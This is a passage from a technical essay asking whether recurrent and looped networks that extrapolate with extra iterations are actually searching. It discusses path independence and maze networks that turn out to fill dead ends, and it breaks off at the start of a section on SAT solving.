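Later work shows that the results depend heavily on the details of training. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024) reports that networks with both remedies but only 32 channels, or internal images, per layer did far worse than the 400-channel networks behind the table. Only 2 of 30 passed 90% on 512-bit strings. Their features tended to grow with every iteration until they overflowed. When Bear and colleagues constrained the block so that each application shrinks the difference between any two sets of features,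 28 of 30 passed. The constrained networks met the same apparent ceiling in chess. Success on easy problems also does not guarantee that a network has found a method that scales, even when its architecture would allow one. The constrained networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the researchers switched to training on 17 by 17 mazes.

Re-feeding the input does not always prevent overthinking. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, studied looped transformers, which repeat a block of layers like those in language models. Each problem describes a simple machine with a few internal states and a table of rules for how input symbols change its state. The network receives the input again at every iteration and has to work out the machine's state and output after each of 32 symbols. Networks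 trained to give the final answer at iteration 32 were always right at that iteration, but only 61% of their answers were still right one iteration later, and 22% at iteration 64.

An adaptation of the progressive loss did not help. Only one of three networks learned the task fully, and its accuracy fell to 27% by iteration 96. When Zhou and colleagues kept the random stopping points but let training adjust the weights through all the iterations, the networks were still 98% accurate at iteration 64. This suggests that varying the stopping point matters more than cutting off the earlier iterations, at least for this architecture and task.

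Other recent networks also overthink. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* links whether a network overthinks to whether its internal state settles down, which is also relevant to path independence. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), recurrent transformers needed more iterations than in training to solve harder problems, but performed worse with too many. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a small recursive network's accuracy on difficult Sudoku puzzles peaked at 62.2%, then fell to 58.1% at four times the depth. A redesigned network kept improving over the same range and reached 90.9%.

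A decline in performance after many iterations is weak evidence for or against search, because it depends on how well the network preserves what it has already computed. Training can change that even when the task stays the same.

### Running parity by hand

A rule simple enough to carry out on paper produces both the extra-computation gain and extrapolation. Write the input bits as x₁, x₂ and so on, and start with an output row of zeros. At every pass, replace each output bit yᵢ, all at the same time, using only the input bit above it and the previous output bit of its left neighbour:

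new yᵢ = 1 if xᵢ and old yᵢ₋₁ differ, and 0 if they are equal.

The first bit has no left neighbour, so the rule uses 0 instead. The whole rule is a table with four entries, one for each combination of two bits.

For the eight-bit input 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1, the first output bit is correct after one pass and never changes again. The network can then use that bit to compute the second, which is correct after two passes. Each later bit takes one more pass.

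| Pass | Settled | Not yet settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 6 | 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 1 0 |
| 7 | 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 | |

A ninth pass changes nothing. The same four entries work for a string of any length n, as long as the rule runs for at least n passes.

Its accuracy on random strings is easy to calculate. After m passes, with m smaller than n, each unsettled output bit gives the parity of only the last m input bits up to its position. All of these are right only if the first n − m input bits are all zeros, so

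A(m, n) = 2^−(n−m) for m < n, and A(m, n) = 1 for m ≥ n.

Suppose that 32 passes were enough for every training string. On 40-bit strings, accuracy would be 1 in 256, or 0.4%, with 32 passes, 50% with 39 and 100% with 40. A researcher who saw only these numbers would find almost no extrapolation with 32 passes and perfect extrapolation with eight more. Yet the rule is an iterative algorithm built from a tiny lookup table, and it keeps a single candidate answer without scoring it or generating alternatives.

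### Signs of the same process in trained networks

The trained networks resemble this rule in several ways. In a 40-bit example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the earlier bits settled first and the last ones settled only at the eleventh iteration. The network therefore settled about 3.6 bits per iteration on average, close to the maximum of four if each of the block's four layers passes information along by one bit.

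Bansal and colleagues let their networks solve 48-bit strings and then flipped a single input bit. Networks with re-feeding corrected their answer, and the time this took fell linearly as the flipped bit moved towards the end of the string. The hand rule behaves the same way. If bit j changes, the outputs from j onwards have to settle again, one per pass, which takes n − j + 1 passes, or 48 passes for the first of 48 bits and one for the last.

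The hand rule also recovers from a damaged draft, because nothing of the starting row remains after n passes. Maze networks with both remedies also recovered. When Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the networks' features, replaced them with zeros or swapped in features from a different maze, the networks still solved every 13 by 13 test maze. Networks without re-feeding solved none after any of these changes.

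A convolutional network is almost forced to work along the string because information can move only a short way in each iteration. Transformers are a better test because their layers can connect distant positions directly. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on running parity and on related tasks that involve combining a sequence of mathematical operations in order. The networks that learned these related tasks generally solved them from left to right too. On one of these tasks, networks trained with as many iterations as symbols settled one symbol per iteration, and those trained with half as many iterations settled two per iteration. Of four networks trained on the original benchmark's 32-bit strings, two extended their method to 128 bits, with accuracies of 100% and 96%, but none solved any 256-bit string.

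The most direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used more complex relatives of running parity. Parity needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", while their machines had four, six or eight. They ran a network on two inputs that differed only in their first eight symbols, and at the eighth iteration they copied the features at the eighth position from one run into the other. If each position builds on the state before it, the altered run should then continue exactly as the source run did. This happened in all ten networks, at all 24 remaining positions, for all 237 pairs of inputs where the switch should have made a difference. These networks were carrying one state forward, step by step, and the experiment showed no sign of a second candidate, which the task doesn't require.

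### Mazes and chess moves that look like candidates

Mazes and chess leave more room for search, and some of the intermediate outputs resemble search. In one maze network from *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, the output at the fourth iteration showed two routes leading away from the start. By the seventh, only the correct one was left. This could be read as a search that compared two routes and kept one.

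A local rule that never compares one route with another would give a similar picture. The rule starts with every open square marked as part of the path. Each pass then erases any marked square, other than the start and the exit, that has only one marked neighbour. Dead ends shrink from their tips, so halfway through, several routes still lead away from the start. In a maze without loops, only the true path remains at the end.

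Zhou and colleagues tested the maze network released by Bansal and colleagues on 32 mazes of 9 by 9 squares. The network solved all of them by iteration 25, and its answers were still correct at iteration 120. But when the researchers froze each pixel's features as soon as its answer became final, the network solved none of the mazes. Freezing the features four iterations later did no harm. A pixel's features therefore keep changing after its answer is correct, and neighbouring pixels depend on those changes. This is consistent with a process that spreads locally through the maze, though a search distributed across many pixels might also depend on such changes.

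In the chess example from the 2021 paper, the network's confidence was the same for every square after one iteration. By the fifteenth, it favoured moving a rook to any of several squares and gave some weight to a queen move that puts the enemy king in check. Later it settled on the rook, and then on where the rook should go. Of all the examples, this comes closest to a list of candidate moves. But any network that narrows down its answer gradually would at some point spread its confidence over several plausible moves. We can't tell from the picture whether the network computed what would happen after any of them.

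Bear and colleagues also tried the travelling salesperson problem, for which comparing candidates would be a natural approach. The aim is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. They trained their constrained network on 15 cities with 45 iterations and tested it on 30 cities with 120. With symmetric random distances, its tours of 30 cities averaged 6.0 in length, compared with 15.0 for random tours and 3.5 for a rule that always goes to the nearest unvisited city. The network had learned something useful that carried over to larger problems, but it did much worse than a rule that never compares two complete tours. This may be partly because its filters see only a small patch of the distance table at a time. Bear and colleagues write that they do not fully understand the algorithm the network uses.

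## Networks that settle on an answer

What a recurrent network does with extra iterations can also be described as settling on an answer, without mentioning plans or candidates. The network is a dynamical system, because its internal state at one iteration, together with the input, determines its state at the next. It is like a ball rolling in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever it starts and gets closer the longer it rolls. If training has put the right answer at the bottom, extra iterations help because they give the network time to get there, and a harder problem has a gentler slope, so the network needs more iterations.

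Write x for the problem, z for the network's state and f for the repeated block, so that each iteration replaces z with f(x, z). A fixed point is a state that the block leaves unchanged:

z* = f(x, z*).

An equilibrium model is a network that takes its answer from a state that its block of layers leaves unchanged. It can reach this state by repeating the block until almost nothing changes, or with a standard equation solver such as Broyden's method. The definition doesn't set a number of iterations, so a harder problem can take more.

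*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) proposes that equilibrium models benefit from extra iterations when they are path independent, meaning that they end in the same behaviour whatever state they start from. It contrasts two rules for updating a single number, z → z + 1 and z → (z + 1)/2. Ten steps of z → z + 1 lead from 0 to 10 and from 100 to 110, so the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps. The rule z → (z + 1)/2 halves the distance to 1 at every step. Ten steps lead from 0 to 0.999 and from 100 to 1.097, and further steps bring both closer to 1 and shrink any error made along the way.

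### Gradient descent on easy and hard problems

Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill on an error function, shows how this produces both of the abilities that people read as signs of search. Take the function

E(u, v) = ½(u² + v²/κ),

whose lowest point is at u = v = 0. The number κ, called the condition number, is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest. With a step size of 1, each step sets u to 0 and multiplies v by (1 − 1/κ). The number of steps needed to reduce v to 1% of its initial value is

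m = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − 1/κ),

which is about 44 for κ = 10 and about 458 for κ = 100.

Suppose a network learned exactly this procedure by training on problems with κ = 10, using 50 steps, and an answer counts as correct if less than 1% of the error remains. With 50 steps, the network would solve all of its training problems but none with κ = 100, where about 61% of the error would remain. With 500 steps, it would solve all the problems of both kinds. It would therefore gain a lot from extra computation and extrapolate perfectly to these harder problems, without comparing any alternatives.

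Anil and colleagues tested trained networks on a related task, inverting matrices with worse condition numbers than those in training. Networks that were less path independent tended to make larger errors.

### Why the input has to stay available

Path independence also helps explain why Bansal and colleagues' networks needed to receive the problem again at every iteration. A path-independent network reaches the same final state from any starting state, so if it received the problem only as part of its starting state, the problem would have no effect on its answer.

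Labovich (2026) proves a related result in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*. Under mild assumptions, a network that doesn't receive the input again has only isolated fixed points, whose positions do not depend on the problem. The input can at most select one from this predetermined list. In Labovich's experiments, such networks trained on 32-bit parity strings solved none of the 512-bit ones. They did solve some harder chess and Sudoku problems, where the board stays the same size and a list learned in training may still help.

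Bear and colleagues went further and constrained their networks in a way that guarantees path independence. If every application of the block multiplies the distance between any two states by at most K, and K is below 1, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem the block has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads to it from any starting state. Bear and colleagues kept K only just below 1, because a strong contraction would erase information before it had travelled far enough. A difference between two states shrinks to a thousandth within ten iterations when K = 0.5, but this can take nearly 700 when K = 0.99.

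The theorem guarantees only that a resting state exists, not that this state holds the correct answer. Labovich points out that a block also satisfies the theorem if it pulls every state to the same point regardless of the problem.

### The alignment score

Most recurrent networks come without any such guarantee, so Anil and colleagues devised a measure of path independence, the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two problems, the procedure is as follows:

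1. Run the network on each problem from its usual starting state, often all zeros, for long enough to reach its final behaviour. Call the final states z₁ and z₂.
2. Run it on both problems again, but start the first from z₂ and the second from z₁.
3. For each problem, compute the cosine similarity between the two final states. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
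4. Average the results.

On the problems (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rule z → (z + x)/2 converges to the problem itself whether it starts from zero or from the other problem's final state, so it scores 1. The rule z → z + x, run for ten steps on the first problem, reaches (10, 0) from zero but (10, 10) from the other problem's final state, so it scores about 0.71.

Swapping is a demanding test because each run starts from a finished answer to a different problem. Anil and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they used an optimizer to search for starting states that would push the final state as far as possible from the original.

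| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score, worst start found | Accuracy, worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 by 13 mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 13 by 13 mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| 64-bit strings, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |
| 64-bit strings, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |

The path-dependent networks are fairly accurate with their original starting state, but their accuracy drops when it changes. Even the original accuracy is a favorable measure, because the researchers stopped these networks after 11 or 12 iterations, when they were most accurate. The path-independent networks ran for up to 500 iterations.

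### Path independence and accuracy

Anil and colleagues trained networks with different depths, solvers and training methods, then ran them for far more iterations than in training. On both parity strings and mazes, networks with higher alignment scores were more accurate. Networks with low scores lost accuracy with extra iterations, even on problems of the training size. The link also held for individual problems. When a generally path-independent network got a string wrong, its state had usually diverged instead of settling.

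To find out whether path independence was responsible, they took 12 parity networks and retrained them with three different changes:

- **Mixed starts.** Half of the training examples began from random noise instead of zeros.
- **Random depth.** The number of iterations varied from one training step to the next.
- **An alignment penalty.** Training punished the network for reaching similar final states from different starts.

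Mixed starts and random depth raised both the alignment scores and accuracy, while the penalty lowered both. Some networks trained with mixed starts for only six iterations did badly when run for six, even on strings of the training length. Given many more iterations, they solved all of those strings and nearly all of the 64-bit ones. They had learned a step that leads to the right answer if repeated enough times, though the six iterations used in training were too few to reach it.

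These experiments are better evidence than the correlation, but each change does more than alter path independence. Random depth directly rewards a network for being right at many stopping points, which may be enough to prevent overthinking. The penalty pushes apart final states that should encode the same answer, so it could reduce accuracy in other ways. Path independence is clearly correlated with the ability to use extra iterations, but how much of that ability it causes is less certain.

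### Correct answers from states that never settle

A path-independent network may enter a limit cycle, a loop of states that repeats forever, rather than reach a fixed point. To be path-independent, it only has to enter the same cycle from every starting state. Anil and colleagues observed this in a maze network that solved 99.98% of mazes by plain iteration and 99.97% with Broyden's method, although the two methods led to different final behaviour.

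Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, measured how common such cycles are. They compared Bansal and colleagues' best maze network with an equilibrium model from Anil and colleagues, using 100 mazes of each size, and recorded the internal states from iteration 3,001 to 3,400. They classified each sequence of states with a technique from topology that grows a ball around every state and counts the separate clumps and the holes that persist. A single clump without a hole means that the network has reached a fixed point. Two clumps mean that it alternates between two states, or between two loops if each clump has a hole.

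Bansal and colleagues' network ended in a two-point cycle on 79 of the 9 by 9 mazes and 98 of the 59 by 59 ones. It reached a fixed point on 15 of the smallest mazes and none of the larger ones. Yet with 3,000 iterations it solved every test maze of the usual kind, up to 99 by 99. The equilibrium model always reached a fixed point, but it made errors on large mazes, particularly those above 59 by 59. Increasing the iterations from 1,000 to 3,000 did not help. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between final behaviour and accuracy.

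A network's answer can settle even if its internal state never does, because many internal states produce the same output. For example, one part of the state may hold the answer while another flips its sign at every iteration. Training rewards only the answer, so it does not penalize the flipping.

The comparison between the two networks is imperfect, because the equilibrium model runs inside Broyden's method, which is designed to find fixed points, while the other network just repeats its block. The equilibrium model's accuracy also depends on how much the solver can store. With what appears to have been the original setting of 40, it failed on every 49 by 49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues raised the setting to 1,000. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the solver. Even so, the cycles rule out the simplest version of the account, in which a network succeeds because its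 state comes to rest. They also mean that a program that waits for the state to stop changing would never stop.

### Training networks to come to rest

Several later projects try to make networks settle anyway, because once a network's state stops changing, further iterations can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), for example, a looped transformer stops when it reaches a fixed point, so easier problems take fewer iterations.

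Viakhirev and colleagues worked out when an answer is safe. Let δₜ be the distance the state moves at iteration t, and μ the distance from the current state to the nearest one that would give a different answer. If

δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + δₜ₊₂ + … < μ,

the answer can never change again. Suppose the next move has length 0.1 and every later move is 10% shorter than the one before. All the remaining moves add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so the answer is final if μ is greater than 1.

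A training penalty on the size of the network's last update encouraged it to settle. On Sudoku puzzles harder than those in training, a network solved 34% when trained with the penalty and 3% without it. On a task about which points in a small graph are connected, removing the penalty left peak accuracy at 97%, but accuracy then fell by up to 37 percentage points by iteration 128. Adding the penalty to a different network raised its accuracy on additions with long carries from 12% to 88%. A penalty only on changes in the answer, which left the internal state free to change, did not work.

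Settling wasn't enough for success. When they removed the part of the Sudoku network that passes information along rows, columns and boxes, its state settled more strongly than any other network's, but it solved no puzzles. Settling also wasn't always necessary to keep an answer. None of the 17 settling networks that had learned their task lost more than 0.4 points of accuracy with extra iterations, but most of the networks that didn't settle also lost little, which fits with Knutson and colleagues' cycles.

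It can be hard to tell whether a network is settling. Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights, repeats a block of layers before it produces each token. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that the model's state changes less and less over 32 iterations, and concludes that the state approaches a fixed point. But shrinking steps don't prove convergence, because steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink, yet their sum grows without limit. Viakhirev and colleagues followed 2,585 tokens and found none that settled. The original paper on the model, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), reports that many tokens converge while others circle or drift, in the same pattern from any starting state.

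### Several resting places

The easy case is a network that can settle in only one state. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) found in *Equilibrium Reasoners* that networks trained on hard Sudoku puzzles can often settle in several states for the same puzzle, some with the right answer and some with a wrong one. Extra iterations don't help a network that has settled in a wrong state, but starting again from a different state might.

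Training networks with random starting states and a little noise at each iteration made them more path independent. On mazes, this raised accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2% with no extra computation at test time. Increasing the iterations from 16 to 64 raised it to 88.9%. Running each maze from 128 random starts and keeping the answer from the run that had settled best raised it to 93.0%. On Sudoku, the same three stages gave accuracies of 86.4%, 93.0% and 99.8%.

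Huang and colleagues call this process "adaptive search". In the narrow sense, only the choice among the 128 restarts is a search, and the evaluation code makes that choice, just as it picked the most confident answer from Schwarzschild and colleagues' networks. How well it works to choose the best-settled run also depends on training. In a network trained without random starts and noise, this method could be less reliable than a majority vote, because the network also settled on wrong answers.

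### How the computation ends and how it gets there

The stable-state account and the search account can both be true of the same network. A network that compared every route through a maze, kept the shortest and then stopped changing would be path independent. The hand rule for running parity, which works along the string one bit at a time, is also path independent. A high alignment score shows that the starting state does not affect the answer, but it is compatible with almost any method of reaching that answer.

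Zhang and colleagues make this limitation precise. Once a network has reached a fixed point, skipping an iteration changes nothing and successive iterations look alike, whatever happened earlier. They trained 64 looped transformers that were all perfect at the training length but solved anywhere from none to all of the longer problems. In the 50 that solved enough longer problems to test, skipping one iteration never made a correct answer wrong, so the test could not distinguish the networks that did better on longer problems from those that did worse.

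They propose instead measuring when each output reaches its final value. As the string gets longer, that time stays the same if the network uses a shortcut, but grows in proportion to the length if the network works through the string step by step. In three sets of 16 training runs, measurements of this early phase predicted which networks would generalize, while path-independence scores did not. The scores may have worked better for Anil and colleagues because many of their networks diverged or deteriorated with extra iterations, and an end-state measure can detect those failures.

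## Maze networks tested on mazes with loops

A network's mistakes can sometimes identify its method, although the way it settles does not. The mazes in the original benchmark have no loops, so every correct method gives the same answer on them. To tell the possible methods apart, researchers need mazes on which those methods give different answers.

Knutson and colleagues built mazes with loops for the same two networks whose final states they had classified. They use the names DT-Net for Bansal and colleagues' best maze network and PI-Net for Anil and colleagues' equilibrium model. Each has 0.78 million weights. Earlier tests had made mazes harder only by enlarging them, so Knutson and colleagues changed two other features, the loops and the starting point.

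### Loops and open starts

The generator for the training mazes moves from cell to cell, choosing a random unvisited neighbor each time and opening the wall between them. It backs up when a cell has no unvisited neighbor. This connects every cell without creating a loop. A picture of 9 by 9 squares holds 25 cells, and the generator makes 24 openings between them, leaving 16 walls between neighboring cells closed. To add loops, Knutson and colleagues opened each of these walls with probability p. The cells on either side are already connected by another path, so every extra opening creates a loop.

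The second change was to the start position, which in the training mazes was always a dead end, a square with only one open neighbour. Knutson and colleagues let the start fall on almost any square, so it could have up to four open neighbours.

When only the size changed, DT-Net extrapolated perfectly, solving every test maze up to 99 by 99 with 3,000 iterations.

Moving the start reduced accuracy more than making the maze over a hundred times larger in area. On 9 by 9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. More iterations did not correct the errors. These figures understate the problem, since some of the randomly placed starts were still at dead ends. Accuracy fell with each additional exit in Knutson and colleagues' breakdown by number of exits.

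Loops reduced both networks' accuracy even more. It dropped steeply as soon as p rose above zero, and running the networks for more than 30 iterations made no difference.

### How dead-end filling works

When DT-Net gets these mazes wrong, its output still contains the loops. A standard maze algorithm called dead-end filling makes the same mistake. It is the erasing rule described earlier, which on each pass removes every marked square with only one marked neighbour, except the start and the exit.

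In the maze below, S is the start, E is the exit, # is a wall, and x is a wall that will be opened later.

```
# # # # # # # # #
# S a b c d e E #
# # # f # x # # #
# # j g h i # # #
# # # # # # # # #
```

| Pass | Erased if x is a wall | Erased if x is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i and j | j |
| 2 | h | nothing |
| 3 | g | |
| 4 | f | |

With x closed, the first pass removes the tips i and j. Square g cannot be removed until both h and j are gone. After the fourth pass, only the path S a b c d e E remains.

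A blind corridor of length k takes k passes to erase, because each pass removes only the square at its tip. If a side corridor forks, the part before the fork starts to shrink only after the longer branch is gone. All the side corridors shrink at the same time, so the number of passes a maze needs is the number of squares from the path to the end of its deepest side branch. In the notation used for the two tests, A(m, n) is the share of mazes of size n whose deepest side branch has m squares or fewer. Larger mazes tend to have deeper branches, so they tend to need more passes. The algorithm therefore gains from extra computation and extrapolates to mazes of any size, while storing one mark per square.

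Flooding has a different curve because its running time depends on the length of the path. A maze with a long, winding path and short side branches would be slow for flooding and quick for dead-end filling. Measuring how many iterations a network needs on such mazes would be one way to tell which method it resembles more.

Opening x creates a ring of eight squares, b c d x i h g f. Each has two marked neighbours in the ring, so none ever becomes a dead end. The algorithm erases j and then stops, with both routes from b to d still marked. The upper route passes through one square between b and d and the lower route through five, but the rule cannot select the shorter one.

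The same thing happens in any maze with a loop, so dead-end filling solves only those that have none. An n by n maze of this kind has (n − 1)²/4 walls that could open, so the algorithm's accuracy, once it has run for long enough, is

(1 − p)^((n − 1)²/4).

The formula gives 85% for p = 1% and 52% for p = 4% on 9 by 9 mazes. On 99 by 99 mazes, it gives only 9% even for p = 0.1%. The formula doesn't include the number of passes, so no amount of extra time would help. An iterative algorithm's accuracy can therefore stay flat with more passes on one kind of maze and rise on another, so a flat curve doesn't prove lookup either.

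### Does DT-Net fill dead ends?

To check the resemblance, Knutson and colleagues wrote their own dead-end filler and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The two outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both got wrong.

Part of that agreement is automatic, since dead-end filling gives the correct path in a maze without loops and any network that solves the maze must agree with it. The shared errors are more informative because they are evidence against flooding followed by tracing the route back from the exit, which would find a shortest path, and against any method that picks one of the available routes.

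They probably also count against a less obvious alternative, marking every square that lies on at least one route from start to exit. This method would also keep both sides of a loop on the path, but it would leave out a loop at the end of a side corridor. Dead-end filling keeps both that loop and the corridor leading to it. Such side loops should be common in a large set of random mazes, so the output of a network that left them out would often differ from that of dead-end filling.

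Knutson and colleagues say only that DT-Net "emulates" the algorithm, because two methods can give the same final answers by different steps. Stronger evidence would show that DT-Net's steps match the algorithm's. Knutson and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023), with some evidence of this kind.

The online post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* shows the steps for a single maze. Its author, working with the AI safety organization FAR AI in February 2023, trained Bansal and colleagues' architecture on 9 by 9 mazes and plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33 by 33 maze. Dead ends turned dark first, and the darkness spread back along the corridors, passing each junction only after all but one of the branches had filled. The author worked out the procedure from the pictures and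 later learned that it already had a name. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, a post proposing research on maze-solving networks, describes the same rule.

PI-Net is a less clear case. Its answers seldom match those of dead-end filling exactly, but they usually look much the same, with some pieces of the marked corridors missing. Knutson and colleagues think it learned a poorer approximation of the same algorithm.

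DT-Net's version of dead-end filling is also only an approximation, as its results on mazes with open starts show. Dead-end filling never erases the start, so it solves a loopless maze wherever the start lies, but DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of the small loopless mazes with open starts. Sometimes it got only one or two squares wrong, and sometimes it missed large stretches of the correct path. Apart from the number of exits, Knutson and colleagues found no pattern that separated the mazes it solved from those it didn't.

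The FAR AI post suggests a possible cause. In its account, bright marks spread outward from the start while dark ones spread inward from the dead ends. If the start is a dead end, its only neighbour must be on the path, so the network can safely mark that neighbour immediately. If the start has three exits in a loopless maze, two of them lead only to dead ends, and marks spreading from the start might enter those corridors too.

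This conjecture would explain why accuracy falls with the number of exits and why the share of failures stays about the same as mazes grow. It also fits the examples of failed 9 by 9 mazes, where many of the errors are at or right next to the start. It does not explain the missing stretches of path.

The network's internal computation also differs from simple dead-end filling. Zhou and colleagues found that a maze network released by Bansal and colleagues solved no mazes when they froze each pixel's features as soon as its answer was final. A simple dead-end filler would still work under this restriction, because an erased square never changes again and a square on the path never changes at all. The network must therefore be passing along more information than the mark in its output.

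Even so, loops provide the best behavioural evidence so far about how DT-Net works, and that evidence counts against search. These mazes are perhaps the first in which the network could take either of two routes, and it keeps both instead of selecting one.

### Training on mazes with loops

The failure might come from the architecture or from the training data, but the architecture alone is unlikely to explain it. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) studied networks in which every square repeatedly updates itself from its neighbours by the same rule, much as in DT-Net. They set the weights of such networks by hand to find shortest paths by breadth-first search, and also trained networks to do it.

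Knutson and colleagues therefore trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes, some of which had loops. They used the DT-Net architecture and a simpler equilibrium model called IT-Net, because PI-Net's training code had proved hard to adapt. Their baseline was a feed-forward network with 30 layers and 8.9 million weights, which cannot run for longer. They trained each network on one value of p, from 0 to 99%, and tested it on a range of maze sizes and values of p, with 1,000 mazes for each combination. They counted any valid path of minimal length as correct.

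When a few extra openings were added to the training mazes, by raising p from 0 to 1%, accuracy averaged over all the test mazes rose sharply, most of all for DT-Net. In *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, a thesis on the same experiments, Knutson (2025) takes this as a sign that training had switched the network to a different algorithm.

However, the training data changed more than p = 1% suggests. With 16 walls that might open, about 15% of the training mazes have at least one loop. Dead-end filling gives the wrong answer on these thousands of mazes. Average accuracy also rose partly because most of the test mazes had loops, as Knutson and colleagues point out, so adding loops made the training mazes more like the test mazes.

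However, DT-Net trained without loops solved larger mazes perfectly, but both recurrent designs became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes as p increased in training. The networks' answers also became harder to match with any algorithm. Knutson and colleagues could find no rule for which combinations of size and loops a network would solve, except that accuracy fell with distance from the training data. This is roughly what learned pattern matching would produce, though an unreliable version of a better algorithm might produce similar results.

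The paper is therefore more cautious than the thesis. It treats the jump as a possible sign of a new algorithm, but says it is hard to be confident that any of the retrained networks behaves algorithmically. The data support this caution, because if training had simply replaced dead-end filling with breadth-first search, the networks should have learned to solve mazes with loops without losing the ability to solve large mazes.

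One reason for the loss may be that the task with loops is harder to learn. Dead-end filling needs one local rule and one mark per square. A shortest-path method has to spread out from the start, record which neighbor each square was reached from, and then trace these records back from the exit. Mazes of 9 by 9 squares may be too small to force a network to learn all of this in a way that works on larger mazes. Bear and colleagues had a similar problem even without loops, when their networks learned trivial solutions on mazes of this size.

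When trained only on mazes without loops, IT-Net handled loops better than the other networks trained on the same data. In one looped maze from the paper, it drew a shortest path different from the one in the answer key, and in another it drew a valid path that was longer than necessary. Two networks can thus solve the same training mazes perfectly but respond differently to loops, so the training data did not fully determine what they learned.

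### A wrong goal or an unfair test

Knutson and colleagues suggest that DT-Net's failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its abilities but uses them for the wrong goal, as in Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example. On loopless mazes, "mark the shortest path", "mark a path" and "mark whatever isn't a dead end" all produce the same picture, so training cannot distinguish between them. Knutson and colleagues wonder whether these networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits.

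Knutson and colleagues concede that the failure is "perhaps unsurprising", since the networks were not trained on mazes with loops. In the first version of their paper, they go further and call the task, as the training data define it, ill-posed on such mazes. The networks had learned to find the only path, and the new mazes had several. A person might take the goal to be finding the shortest path, or any path, but nothing in the training data indicates either goal.

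The training data contained no mazes with loops, but it contained no mazes of 99 by 99 squares either. If success on the larger mazes is evidence that the network learned a general method for solving mazes, failure on other unfamiliar mazes has to count as evidence about how general that method is. The missing training examples are therefore a fair defence of the network, but they don't justify inferring search from extrapolation. The network's algorithm, dead-end filling, explains both results because it works on mazes of any size but fails when a maze has a loop.

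The reply is also much weaker for open starts, because those mazes still have exactly one path and may be no larger than the training mazes, so the task is as well-posed as before. Goal misgeneralization doesn't fit these failures well either. On a looped maze, DT-Net removes the dead ends and leaves the rest, which looks like skilled pursuit of the wrong target, but with an open start it makes scattered errors that serve no obvious goal. A learned rule that relied on a feature shared by all the training mazes would account for both failures without requiring the network to have a goal.

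Extrapolation in one direction is weak evidence of extrapolation in another. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) reports the reverse pattern. Its models, trained to find shortest paths, transferred well to new maps but consistently failed on longer paths, and extra computation at test time improved performance without fixing this failure.

### Whether dead-end filling is search

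Dead-end filling is not search under the narrow definition, because it never produces alternative plans, assigns a value to a route or chooses between routes. In the terminology used here, it is an iterative algorithm that keeps one draft of the answer and removes whatever cannot be part of the answer.

The broad definition is harder to apply. The FAR AI researcher was looking for examples of learned optimizers, and the post concludes that the network is "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. The algorithm is easy to redirect. If it spares a different pair of squares from erasure, it finds the path between those, and if it spares three squares in a loopless maze, it leaves the smallest set of corridors that joins all three. One could also describe it as a search by elimination that starts with every square that might be on the path and narrows them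 down.

But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a scoring rule explicitly represented inside the system, and dead-end filling has none. It erases a square that has only one marked neighbour, without measuring how good the whole answer is. An observer could invent a score, such as the number of dead ends left, and note that the algorithm reduces it to zero. But by that standard almost any procedure that finishes its work would be an optimizer, and so would the bottle cap that the definition is meant to exclude. Gradient descent meets the requirement because it computes the slope of an error function and follows it. Dead-end filling is therefore not search under the broad definition either, unless "optimizer" means only something that reliably reaches a result.

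The post's author reached a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. The network could pursue such a limited range of goals that it was of little use for studying more capable optimizers, and the research moved on to a network that plays Sokoban.

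## A network that solves logic formulas by passing messages

A simple local rule solves every maze without loops, so a network can solve these mazes without searching. Logic formulas are a harder test because no known rule of that kind solves them all efficiently and the standard programs for solving them use search. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT on logic formulas and concluded that it had learned to search.

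### Boolean satisfiability

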